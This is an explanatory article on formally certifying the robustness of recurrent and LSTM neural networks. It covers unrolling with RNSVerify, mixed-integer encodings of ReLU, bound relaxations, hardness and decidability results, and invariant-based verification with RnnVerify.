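# Certified robustness of recurrent and LSTM networks

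## What does it mean to certify a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each element to the next. Engineers use RNNs for speech recognition, text classification, forecasting and predicting vehicles' paths. As with other neural networks, a small, deliberately chosen change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, can make an RNN switch to a wrong answer. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size, made to a given input sequence, changes the network's answer.

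Verification analyses the formula that a network computes and covers every input in a region at once. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a speech recogniser that receives a recording of the word "stop". The aim is to prove that no noise below a given loudness changes the output to "go". Testing cannot prove this, because when an attack algorithm finds no harmful perturbation, a better algorithm might still find one.

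Certification proves robustness rather than correctness because correctness is extremely hard to define mathematically. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of defining which pictures show a dog. Without such a definition, nobody can prove that a classifier is correct, but it is still possible to state and prove that small changes to a given picture leave its class the same.

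### The two kinds of network

The plain form, the vanilla RNN, has a single update rule. Let the input be a sequence of $m$ vectors $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$, the frames, and let $a^{(k)}$ be the hidden state after frame $k$. Then

$$a^{(k)} = \varphi\left(W^{aa} a^{(k-1)} + W^{ax} x^{(k)} + b^{a}\right), \qquad F(X) = W^{Fa} a^{(m)} + b^{F}.$$

The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned in training and are the same at every time step. The activation function $\varphi$ acts on each coordinate separately. It is usually tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The quantity inside the brackets is called the pre-activation. After the last frame, the network computes a score $F_i(X)$ for each class $i$ and outputs the class with the highest score.

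The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a second vector, the cell state $c^{(k)}$, and controls it through gates. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, the first work to compute certified bounds for LSTMs, write the update as six equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
i^{(k)} &= \sigma\left(W^{ix}x^{(k)} + W^{ia}a^{(k-1)} + b^{i}\right)\\
f^{(k)} &= \sigma\left(W^{fx}x^{(k)} + W^{fa}a^{(k-1)} + b^{f}\right)\\
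g^{(k)} &= \tanh\left(W^{gx}x^{(k)} + W^{ga}a^{(k-1)} + b^{g}\right)\\
o^{(k)} &= \sigma\left(W^{ox}x^{(k)} + W^{oa}a^{(k-1)} + b^{o}\right)\\
c^{(k)} &= f^{(k)} \odot c^{(k-1)} + i^{(k)} \odot g^{(k)}\\
a^{(k)} &= o^{(k)} \odot \tanh\left(c^{(k)}\right)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ is the sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A "gate" multiplies a number by a sigmoid output, so it keeps only a fraction of that number.

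- The forget gate $f$ sets the fraction of the old cell state that survives.
- The vector $g$ holds candidate new content. Ko and colleagues list it as the cell gate, though it can be negative and does not work as a fraction.
- The input gate $i$ sets how much of that candidate enters the cell state.
- The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell state shows in the hidden state, which is what the next time step and the final scores depend on.

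Suppose one entry of the old cell state is 2, with $f = 0.9$, $i = 0.5$ and $g = -0.4$. The new entry is $0.9 \cdot 2 + 0.5 \cdot (-0.4) = 1.6$, and with $o = 0.5$ the hidden state becomes $0.5 \cdot \tanh(1.6) \approx 0.46$. Like the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates its state through gates.

### Local robustness

Fix one input sequence $X_0$ that the network assigns to its true class $j$, and fix a perturbation set $S$, the collection of all inputs for which the answer must stay the same. The network is locally robust at $X_0$ if the true class beats every other class everywhere in $S$:

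$$\min_{X \in S}\; \min_{i \neq j}\; \left(F_j(X) - F_i(X)\right) > 0.$$

The difference $F_j - F_i$ is the margin. A certificate is local, meaning that a certificate for one recording gives no information about the next, so papers report how many test inputs were certified or the average size of the region proved safe.

In most of this literature $S$ is an $\ell_p$ ball around each frame, so frame $k$ may move to any vector within distance $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The index $p$ sets how distance is measured. With $p = \infty$, every number in the frame may change by up to $\varepsilon$; with $p = 2$, the distance is the Euclidean length of the change; with $p = 1$, it is the sum of the absolute changes. Because the limit applies to each frame separately, the total change can exceed $\varepsilon$. Ko and colleagues note that the total limit is $m^{1/p}\varepsilon$ for a sequence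 of $m$ frames, so a Euclidean radius of 0.2 per frame over four frames permits an overall change of length 0.4.

### Exact answers and what they cost

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it also proves every true one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

For ReLU networks, sound and complete methods exist. A ReLU has two states, active (it passes its input on) and inactive (it outputs 0). Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is a linear function, and standard linear programming can decide whether some input in a region bounded by linear constraints gives a wrong answer. The difficulty is that a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a solver that puts off splitting the problem into these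 cases for as long as it can, and they proved properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The solver either finds an input that violates the property or shows that none exists.

Katz and colleagues also argued that the bad worst case is no accident of their method. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a linear property is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts adversarial robustness among the properties that can be written in this linear form. The argument translates a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT one has a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other", and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. For inputs that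 are 0 or 1, the expression

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and otherwise equals 0. One ReLU therefore computes one clause. Adding up $n$ clauses gives $n$ exactly when all of them hold, so a fast method for deciding whether the network can output $n$ would be a fast method for 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the original proof. It treated the encoding of true and false as real numbers too loosely, and it set no limit on the length of the numbers in a counterexample, which is needed to guarantee that a counterexample can be checked quickly. They repaired both parts of the proof, confirmed the result, and showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. A vanilla ReLU RNN that reads a sequence of length one is such a network,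 so the hardness result also applies to recurrent networks. Longer sequences make the problem harder in practice. With 32 hidden units and 14 frames, copying the update once per time step (unrolling) produces 448 ReLUs.

The two-state trick does not work for tanh and sigmoid because these curves have no linear pieces to enumerate. Most verifiers for LSTMs are sound but incomplete.

### Bounds in place of exact values

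The verifier over-approximates the network's outputs by computing a region that contains every output the network can produce on the input set $S$, and probably others. If the true class has the highest score throughout that region, it also has the highest score for every input in $S$.

A toy classifier with one tanh unit illustrates the two basic techniques. Its input is a single number $x$, originally 0. The true class has the score $\tanh(x) + 0.5$ and its only rival has the score $0.5x$, so the true class leads by 0.5 to 0 at $x = 0$. The classifier is robust for $x$ between −1 and 1 if the true class leads throughout that range. Calculus shows that it does, because the margin $\tanh(x) - 0.5x + 0.5$ never falls below about 0.23 there.

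Interval bounds keep only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Since tanh is increasing, $\tanh(x)$ lies between −0.762 and 0.762. The true class therefore scores at least −0.262 and the rival at most 0.5, which gives a worst-case margin of −0.762. The proof fails because interval bounds do not record that both scores depend on the same $x$. The two worst cases cannot happen together, since the low score for the true class needs $x = -1$ and the high score for the rival needs $x = 1$.

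Linear relaxation keeps part of that dependence. It encloses the curve, over the known range, between two straight lines:

$$0.42x - 0.342 \;\le\; \tanh(x) \;\le\; 0.42x + 0.342 \qquad \text{for } -1 \le x \le 1.$$

(The slope 0.42 is that of tanh at the two ends of the range.) Putting the lower line into the margin gives

$$(0.42x - 0.342) - 0.5x + 0.5 = -0.08x + 0.158,$$

and this is smallest at $x = 1$, where it equals 0.078. That is positive, and so the input now has a certificate, although the bound is well below the true minimum of 0.23.

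In a real network the verifier repeats this for every unit. It needs intervals to set the range over which it draws each pair of lines. It then replaces each unit by its lines, working back from the output until only the inputs remain, which is called backsubstitution. How much this helps depends on which quantity is bounded. Ryou and colleagues bound the difference between two scores, as in the calculation above. Ko and colleagues state a stricter test, in which the lowest possible score of the true class must exceed the highest possible score of each rival. The toy classifier fails that test on the range from −1 to 1 even with the lines, because bounding the two scores separately again ignores that they share the same $x$. In larger networks the lines still help with such a test, since the same input reaches a single score through many hidden units.

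A proof can fail even when the network is robust. The interval calculation gave a margin of −0.762 for a classifier that is robust on the whole range in question, and no input produces that margin. In an LSTM example from Ryou and colleagues, the first set of bounds shows only that the margin is at least −0.11, but a refined set for the same cell and inputs proves it positive. For this reason, the verifier in Lin and Hong's *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) returns "Unknown" rather than "not robust" when it runs out of refinements to try. Any table that reports the share of certified inputs therefore understates the share of robust ones, by an amount that can't be determined from the table.

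### Certified radius, true minimum, attack size

So far $\varepsilon$ was given in advance. One can also ask how large it may become, and three numbers could be mistaken for the answer.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | A size of perturbation that the verifier has proved safe | 0.34 with intervals, about 1.05 with the lines |
| True minimum perturbation | The smallest change that alters the answer | About 2.99 |
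| Attack size | The size of a change that somebody found and that does alter the answer | 3.5, for an attack that happens to try $x = 3.5$ |

The certified radius is a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's output, and the attack size is an upper bound. A better verifier raises the certified radius and a better attack lowers the attack size, without changing the network. So a small certified radius is weak evidence of fragility, and a large attack size is weak evidence of safety.

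The certified radius has no simple formula because the lines depend on $\varepsilon$. A larger perturbation widens every range, and the lines fit worse over a wider range. Ko and colleagues therefore use binary search. They compute the bounds for one value of $\varepsilon$, then raise it if the bounds guarantee that the true class scores highest and lower it if they don't. They stop when the gap between the largest $\varepsilon$ that succeeded and the smallest that failed is small enough.

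In one of their results, for an LSTM with 32 hidden units that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset in four frames, the average certified radius in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.0202 and the average successful attack has size 0.2546. The true average radius lies between the two. The average attack is more than twelve times the size of the average certified radius, and we can't determine from these two numbers alone whether the gap comes from a loose verifier or a weak attack.

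### What recurrence adds

By 2019, verifiers based on linear relaxation existed for feed-forward networks, in which information passes once from input to output. Ko and colleagues list three reasons why these verifiers did not directly apply to recurrent networks.

A recurrent network receives input at every step, whereas the earlier methods assumed that the whole input enters at the bottom layer. Each frame adds a new perturbation to a hidden state already uncertain from the frames before. Lin and Hong describe how the error of each relaxation also feeds back through the recurrent connection and builds up over time, loosening the bounds. They find the worst errors where the range of a pre-activation includes zero. For a ReLU, the relaxation is exact on a range entirely above or below zero, because the function is a straight line there.

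In a vanilla RNN, every nonlinear step is a function of one variable, so a verifier can enclose it between two lines. An LSTM also contains products such as $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ and $\sigma(v)\,z$, where both $v$ and $z$ vary with the input. Ko and colleagues call this cross-nonlinearity. Each product is a curved surface over two variables, so the verifier needs planes above and below it instead of lines. According to Ryou and colleagues, the surface is neither convex nor concave, and the best planes have no closed-form solution, unlike the best lines for ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. The verifier must enclose three of these surfaces for each hidden unit at each time step: the old cell state with the forget gate, the candidate with the input gate, and the new cell state with the output gate. An LSTM with 32 hidden units and 14 frames has 1,344. Six years after Ko and colleagues' paper, Lin, Chen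 and colleagues (2025) still name these products as the challenge of the field in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*.

The last difficulty is that attacks differ in how many inputs they change. Camera noise affects all frames alike, but the least noticeable attack on a sentence may be to change a single word. That attack calls for a separate radius for each word, with the rest of the sentence held fixed, rather than one radius that applies to all frames at once. Ko and colleagues compute these separate radii for a network that sorts questions by topic. Each radius is a distance in the space of embeddings, the vectors by which the network represents words, and may not correspond to any actual word substitution.

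## How did Akintunde et al. reduce a recurrent network to a feed-forward one?

Before 2019, exact verifiers for ReLU networks worked only on feed-forward networks. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) adapted them to recurrent networks by unrolling each one into a feed-forward network with one copy of the update per time step. For sequences of one fixed length, the two networks compute the same output, so any property proved for one also holds for the other. Their tool, RNSVerify, writes the unrolled network as a system of linear constraints and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Their university, Imperial College London, offers the source code and describes RNSVerify as an extension of an earlier tool for feed-forward networks.

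### Verifying an agent

The systems in the paper are agents, which are controllers that repeatedly observe their environment and choose an action. At each time step the environment has a state, for instance the angle and speed of a pendulum. An observation function turns this state into what the agent receives, which may be less than the whole state. The agent's recurrent network maps the sequence of all observations so far to an action, and a transition function maps the current state and the action to the next state.

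Linear constraints must describe the observation function, the transition function and the set of initial states. If the physics is not linear, the user replaces it with a linear approximation, and the proof holds for the approximation.

The properties come from a simplified version of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Let $C$ be a comparison between quantities in the environment's state, or several such comparisons joined by "or". RNSVerify accepts two forms of property:

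- $X^k C$: after $k$ time steps, $C$ holds.
- $C_1 U^{\le k} C_2$: $C_2$ holds within $k$ time steps, and $C_1$ holds until then.

For a cart on a track of length 100, $X^5(x_0 \le 10)$ means that after five time steps the cart is at most 10 units from the start. The system satisfies a property if every path from an initial state satisfies it. The language has no "and" because the procedure negates $C$. Negating "A or B" gives "not A and not B", which adds two constraints to the list, whereas negating "A and B" would give a choice between constraints.

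This differs from the robustness question of the previous section. In Akintunde et al.'s setting, only the initial state is uncertain and everything afterwards follows from it, whereas in a robustness query every frame of the input can vary independently. They note that work on adversarial examples has different aims from theirs, and they test no text.

### Two ways to unroll

Suppose the network takes $m$ frames of $d$ numbers each and has $h$ hidden units. Let $W^{ax}$, $W^{aa}$ and $W^{Fa}$ be the weight matrices of the vanilla RNN introduced above. Akintunde and colleagues omit the bias vectors and also apply a ReLU to the output, but neither choice affects the construction.

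A feed-forward network receives its whole input at the first layer, but the recurrent update uses frame $k$ only at step $k$. The unrolled network must therefore pass later frames through its layers until the steps that use them. The two unrollings pass these frames on in different forms.

In Input on Start, the first layer multiplies every frame by $W^{ax}$ immediately. Each later layer adds one of these products to the running hidden state and copies the rest. With $I_n$ for the identity matrix, which copies $n$ numbers unchanged, the weights are

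$$V^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} W^{ax} & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & W^{ax} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V^{(l)} = \begin{pmatrix} W^{aa} & I_h & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I_{(m-l)h} \end{pmatrix} \text{ for } 2 \le l \le m, \qquad V^{(m+1)} = W^{Fa}.$$

In Input on Demand, the frames travel in their original form, and each layer multiplies a frame by $W^{ax}$ only when its turn comes:

$$V^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} W^{ax} & 0 \\ 0 & I_{(m-1)d} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V^{(l)} = \begin{pmatrix} W^{aa} & W^{ax} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I_{(m-l)d} \end{pmatrix} \text{ for } 2 \le l \le m, \qquad V^{(m+1)} = W^{Fa}.$$

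(Akintunde and colleagues print the transposes of these matrices, and some of their block sizes are off by one.)

Their illustration has four time steps, two numbers per frame and three hidden units. Under Input on Start, the first layer has $4 \cdot 3 = 12$ units, because it maps all four frames to the size of the hidden state. Under Input on Demand, it has $3 + 3 \cdot 2 = 9$ units, three for the first hidden state and two for each of the three remaining frames. The four hidden layers total 30 units under Input on Start and 24 under Input on Demand, although only 12 units in each network compute hidden states. Input on Demand gives the smaller network whenever a frame has fewer numbers than the hidden state. For a text classifier that reads 100-dimensional word vectors into 32 hidden units, Input on Start would be smaller.

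The units that merely pass values along must not apply a ReLU. Take a network with one hidden unit, $W^{ax} = 2$ and $W^{aa} = 1$, and let it read the frames 1, −3 and 2. Its hidden states are $\mathrm{ReLU}(2) = 2$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 6) = 0$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 4) = 4$. The first layer of Input on Start holds the values 2, −6 and 4. If a ReLU clipped the waiting −6 to 0, the second hidden state would become 2 and the last one 6, so the unrolled network would compute a different function. The formal definitions in the paper list only weights, and its preliminaries announce ReLU for all hidden layers, but the text describes the waiting values as passing "unchanged". The construction works only with that reading. (A network restricted to ReLUs could still carry a value $v$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$, at the price of two units per value.)

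Akintunde and colleagues prove for each unrolling that the unrolled network and the recurrent network give the same output on every input sequence of length $m$. The proof goes layer by layer. After the first layer, the first $h$ units hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{ax}x^{(1)})$, which is the first hidden state. If the first $h$ units of layer $l-1$ hold the hidden state $a^{(l-1)}$, then those of layer $l$ hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{aa}a^{(l-1)} + W^{ax}x^{(l)})$, which is $a^{(l)}$. The last layer applies the same output weights to the same final state as the recurrent network does.

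### From a ReLU to linear constraints

For the unrolled network, RNSVerify uses an encoding that already existed for feed-forward ones. The target is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, encode a single ReLU with pre-activation $z$ and output $y$ by four inequalities and one binary variable $\delta$:

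$$y \ge z, \qquad y \le z + M\delta, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le M(1-\delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

$M$ is a large constant. If $\delta = 0$, the first two inequalities force $y = z$, and the third then requires $z \ge 0$, so the unit is active. If $\delta = 1$, the last two force $y = 0$, and the first requires $z \le 0$, so the unit is inactive. The constraints therefore admit exactly the pairs $(z, y)$ with $y = \max(0, z)$, as long as $M$ is large enough. With $M = 5$ and $z = 10$, neither value of $\delta$ works. The solver would then exclude a possible input, and might report that a property holds because that input was the counterexample.

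Making $M$ larger than necessary keeps the encoding correct but slows the solver. A MILP solver first lets each $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program it can solve quickly. If the result does not settle the question, the solver splits the problem into two smaller ones, with some $\delta$ fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. A larger $M$ loosens the relaxed constraints, so the solver has to split more often. For example, if $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the true output at $z = 1$ is 1, but with $M = 100$ the relaxed constraints allow $y$ to be as high as 50.5. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes this "big-M" encoding as widely used and notes that its strength depends heavily on the size of these coefficients.

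Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, therefore first compute a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ for each pre-activation and put these in place of $M$:

$$y \le z - l\delta, \qquad y \le u(1-\delta).$$

In the example, with $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the relaxed output at $z = 1$ can reach only 1.5. The bounds also make some binary variables unnecessary, because a unit is always active if $l \ge 0$ and always inactive if $u \le 0$.

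Lomuscio and Maganti prove that, if linear constraints describe a set of inputs and a set of outputs, the network can produce an output in the second set from an input in the first exactly when the combined constraints have a solution. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but solvers round numbers, which could make an unsafe output look unreachable. Lomuscio and Maganti therefore add small error terms between the layers, have the solver minimise their sum, and accept a solution if the sum stays below a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ (or $10^{-4}$ for problems with binary inputs).

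### The verification procedure

To check a property $X^k C$, RNSVerify starts with constraints that describe the initial states. For each time step, it adds constraints for the observation, the unrolled network that chooses the action, and the transition to the next state. After $k$ steps, the solutions of this system are exactly the possible paths of length $k$. The tool then adds the negation of $C$ for the final state. If the solver finds a solution, it is a path that violates the property, and the tool returns "False" with the path's states and actions. If no solution exists, the tool returns "True".

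For $C_1 U^{\le k} C_2$ the tool has to check at every step:

1. It adds the constraint that $C_2$ does not hold in the current state. If the system now has no solution, every path has already reached $C_2$, and the answer is "True".
2. Otherwise some paths are still waiting for $C_2$. If any of them violates $C_1$ in the current state, the answer is "False".
3. If none does, the tool extends the remaining paths by one step and repeats the checks. If paths still remain that have not reached $C_2$ when the step limit runs out, the answer is "False".

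Akintunde and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete for any fixed number of steps, meaning that it returns "True" if and only if the system satisfies the property.

This exact reduction makes the system grow quickly, because the agent acts at every step and each action depends on all observations so far. The procedure therefore adds an unrolled network of length one at the first step, another of length two at the second, and so on. After eight steps the system contains $1 + 2 + \dots + 8 = 36$ copies of the recurrent update, although a running agent performs only eight updates.

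### The pendulum experiments

Akintunde et al. tested their method on Pendulum-v0, a standard OpenAI task in which an agent tries to keep a pendulum upright by applying small rotational forces. They trained a ReLU recurrent network with 16 hidden units by Q-learning, in which the network learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action. The network takes the pendulum's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity at every step so far, and outputs one estimate for a force of −1 and one for a force of 1. The agent applies the force with the higher estimate. A ReLU feed-forward network modelled the pendulum's physics.

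The initial states covered angles from 0 to $\pi/64$ (just under 3 degrees to the right) and angular velocities from 0 to 0.3. The property, $X^n(\theta > -\varepsilon)$, was that after $n$ steps the pendulum leans less than $\varepsilon$ to the left. Four values of $\varepsilon$ from $\pi/10$ to $\pi/70$ and one to eight steps gave 32 cases. The tool solved each one with both unrollings on a laptop-class processor with 4 GB of memory. Selected results follow, with the solver's time in seconds.

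| Steps | Variables, on Start | Variables, on Demand | $\varepsilon = \pi/10$, on Start | $\varepsilon = \pi/10$, on Demand | $\varepsilon = \pi/70$, on Start | $\varepsilon = \pi/70$, on Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 0.197 | 0.253 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.578 | 2.176 | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 73.97 | 13.99 | 23.99 | 0.359 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54.30 | 31.93 | 207.8 | 0.478 |
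| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 | 0.689 | 243.3 | 0.703 |

Input on Demand was faster in all but five of the timings reported by Akintunde and colleagues, although they write that it performed better in all cases. The five exceptions are at two or three steps, with differences of less than 0.3 seconds. From four steps onwards, Input on Demand is faster for every $\varepsilon$, and at eight steps it is roughly 340 to 1,000 times faster. They think the likely cause is its smaller constraint problem. But at eight steps the problem is smaller only by a factor of about 2.2, and the extra variables in the larger problem largely hold copies of values waiting to be used, which a solver could in principle substitute away. The paper has no experiment that isolates the cause.

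The times do not rise steadily with the number of steps. With $\varepsilon = \pi/10$, Input on Demand took almost 32 seconds for seven steps and 0.7 seconds for eight. A plausible explanation is that the property was true at seven steps and false at eight. A solver can stop at the first counterexample, but it must rule out every possibility to confirm a property. If so, the eight-step times measure how fast the solver finds a violation, and how long it takes to prove safety over eight steps remains unclear.

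For three steps and $\varepsilon = \pi/70$, the tool returned a counterexample in which the pendulum starts upright and motionless, and the agent pushes it in the same direction three times. The pendulum ends at an angle of −0.046, just beyond the limit of −0.045, and is still falling. Akintunde and colleagues suggest retraining the agent after finding such a counterexample and verifying it again.

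### A robustness query in the same form

The same machinery can certify a classifier, although the paper contains no such experiment. Lomuscio and Maganti point out that the search for adversarial inputs is a special case of reachability in which the input set surrounds one particular input. For a recurrent classifier, take a sequence with frames $x_0^{(1)}, \dots, x_0^{(m)}$ and true class $j$. The program needs the following constraints:

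- for each frame, $x_0^{(k)} - \varepsilon \le x^{(k)} \le x_0^{(k)} + \varepsilon$ in every coordinate, which describes the $\ell_\infty$ ball;
- the encoding of the network unrolled to length $m$;
- for one rival class $i$, the condition $F_i \ge F_j$.

The classifier is robust at that input if this program has no solution for any rival class. Any solution contains an adversarial sequence. Treating $\varepsilon$ as a variable and minimising it gives the true minimum perturbation instead of a lower bound. Because a classifier produces only one output, after the last frame, this needs only one unrolled network, not the 36 copies used in the agent setting.

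In the one-unit network from above, let the score of the true class be the last hidden state, which is 4 for the frames 1, −3 and 2, and let the only rival have a constant score of 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the pre-activations at the three steps lie between 1 and 3, between −6 and −2, and between 3 and 5. The unit cannot switch on or off at any step, so the program needs no binary variables, and the true class keeps the higher score, with at least 3. For $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the first two ranges include zero, so the program needs two binary variables. Minimising $\varepsilon$ gives 1.5, the smallest value that allows a tie, because the last frame can then drop from 2 to 0.5 and lower the score of the true class to 1.

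How far this would scale is hard to infer from the pendulum, where the solver searched over only two unknown numbers, the initial angle and velocity. A robustness query on a handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 unknowns, one for each pixel. However, many units stay in a fixed state under small perturbations, which is largely why Tjeng and colleagues could verify properties of feed-forward networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. On one MNIST classifier trained for robustness, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per input. When they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of the small region around each one, the average time rose to 58 seconds, and the average number of linear programs in the search rose from about 2 to about 650. An unrolled recurrent network would benefit less if the range of possible hidden states widens from step to step, because more units could then change state.

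### The limits of unrolling

A proof for eight steps does not cover a ninth. Each length needs its own unrolled network and solver run, so no finite number of runs can prove that an agent stays safe indefinitely.

The unrolled network also grows with the sequence. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, whose tool RnnVerify avoids unrolling, note in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) that real applications can involve hundreds of time steps. Unrolling multiplies the size of the network by the number of steps, so 16 hidden units and 100 steps give up to $2^{1600}$ combinations of ReLU states. A solver rarely has to check more than a tiny fraction of them, but this isn't guaranteed in advance. Tjeng and colleagues observe that under a time limit, a complete verifier leaves some questions open, just as an incomplete one does.

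Akintunde et al. judged the tool's performance promising and wrote that it scales well with the number of steps. This is a generous conclusion to draw from eight steps with one small network. Alessio Lomuscio, who co-wrote the paper, and Hosseini later stated in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2023) that the approach does not scale to large networks or long runs, and they proposed an encoding that uses fewer variables.

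The method also depends on ReLU, because linear constraints with a binary variable cannot exactly express sigmoid, tanh or the gate products of an LSTM. One could replace these functions with piecewise-linear approximations, as Akintunde and colleagues did with the pendulum's physics, but the result would then apply to the LSTM only with a proven bound on the approximation error. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) write in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* that their more general framework can accommodate LSTMs, but the recurrent agents in their experiments are RNNs.

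### Why sigmoid and tanh are harder in principle

ReLU networks have exact verifiers, though they can be slow. For networks with sigmoid and tanh, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always find the exact answer. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this question to one that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had shown that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether this is still possible if the statements can also include the exponential function, and the problem remains open.

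One direction of the connection is simple. The equation $y = \sigma(x)$ says the same as

$$(e^x + 1)\,y = e^x,$$

and a similar equation expresses tanh. Any verification question about a network with these functions therefore translates into a statement of the kind Tarski asked about, and an algorithm for his problem would also verify such networks. This covers an LSTM unrolled to a fixed length too, since its gate products are ordinary multiplications.

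For the converse, Isac and colleagues assume an exact verifier and use it to decide Tarski's statements. Their construction needs a further activation function, NLReLU, defined as $\tau(x) = \ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1)$. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \tau(x) = \ln(x),$$

because the terms $\ln(1-x)$ and $\ln(1+x)$ cancel. So the three activation functions together can express the logarithm. The logarithm gives multiplication, through $\ln(ab) = \ln(a) + \ln(b)$, and also a restricted form of the exponential function that earlier work had shown to be sufficient. Verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU is therefore decidable exactly if Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

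Few networks use NLReLU, and without it only the first direction holds. So even if the answer to Tarski's question is no, an exact verifier for sigmoid and tanh alone might still exist. Isac and colleagues aim to remove NLReLU in future work. They also cite an earlier result that networks with sigmoidal activations and a single hidden layer are decidable. But an unrolled vanilla RNN has one hidden layer per time step, so for recurrent networks this result covers only sequences of length one.

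The obstacle applies to exact verification. If the verifier is allowed to be wrong when the output is within a chosen tolerance of the threshold, the reachability problem becomes decidable for sigmoid and tanh networks as well. It is then NP-complete, like exact verification for ReLU networks.

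## Can a recurrent network be verified without unrolling it?

Several later methods avoid building the large network that unrolling produces for a long sequence. RnnVerify bounds the hidden state with a formula that depends on the time step, then checks a single update. Star sets and hybrid zonotopes carry the set of all possible hidden states from one step to the next. Some methods for agents can also prove properties of runs with no time limit. The tests of all these methods used only ReLU networks. Another approach does cover LSTMs by learning a simpler model from the network's outputs, but its positive results hold only with a certain probability.

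### Invariants

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every update preserves. Computer scientists use invariants to prove facts about program loops without following each pass, and a recurrent network is such a loop. In RnnVerify, Jacoby and colleagues use invariants that bound the hidden state as a function of the time step $t$.

Their running example has one hidden unit, which is also the output:

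$$a^{(t)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(a^{(t-1)} + x^{(t)}\right), \qquad a^{(0)} = 0, \qquad -3 \le x^{(t)} \le 3.$$

The task is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. A suitable invariant is $a^{(t)} \le 3t$. It holds at $t = 0$, where both sides are 0. If it holds at step $t-1$, then

$$a^{(t)} \le \mathrm{ReLU}\left(3(t-1) + 3\right) = 3t,$$

so it also holds at step $t$. By induction it holds at every step, and after five steps the output is at most 15.

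RnnVerify leaves this reasoning to Marabou, a verifier for feed-forward networks. It builds a "snapshot network", which contains one copy of the update, with the old hidden state as an ordinary input and one extra input for the time $t$. Marabou then answers two questions:

1. If the old hidden state satisfies the bound, can the new one break it? If not, the bound is an invariant.
2. If the old hidden state satisfies the bound, can the output violate the property at any time up to the limit? If not, the property holds.

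The snapshot network is the same size for five steps as for five hundred.

The tool also has to find the invariant. For a single unit, it tries bounds of the form $a^{(t)} \le \alpha t$ and uses binary search to look for the slope $\alpha$. In the example, a search between 0 and 8 starts with $\alpha = 4$. This bound is an invariant, but it allows an old state of 16 at the fifth step and therefore an output of 19, so the tool lowers $\alpha$. The next candidate, 2, does not give an invariant, because the first input can already raise the state to 3. The third candidate, 3, passes both checks.

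When a layer has several units, each unit's new value depends on the old values of the others, so loosening one bound can invalidate another. RnnVerify therefore uses a mixed-integer linear program to choose all the slopes of a layer together, keeping the upper and lower lines as close as possible. This program contains constraints for every time step, but only for one layer at a time. Jacoby and colleagues report that it was never the bottleneck, and that checking the invariants in Marabou took 85% of the running time.

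### What RnnVerify proved

Jacoby and colleagues first compared RnnVerify with the unrolling tool RNSVerify on a small speaker-recognition network. For a sequence of 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

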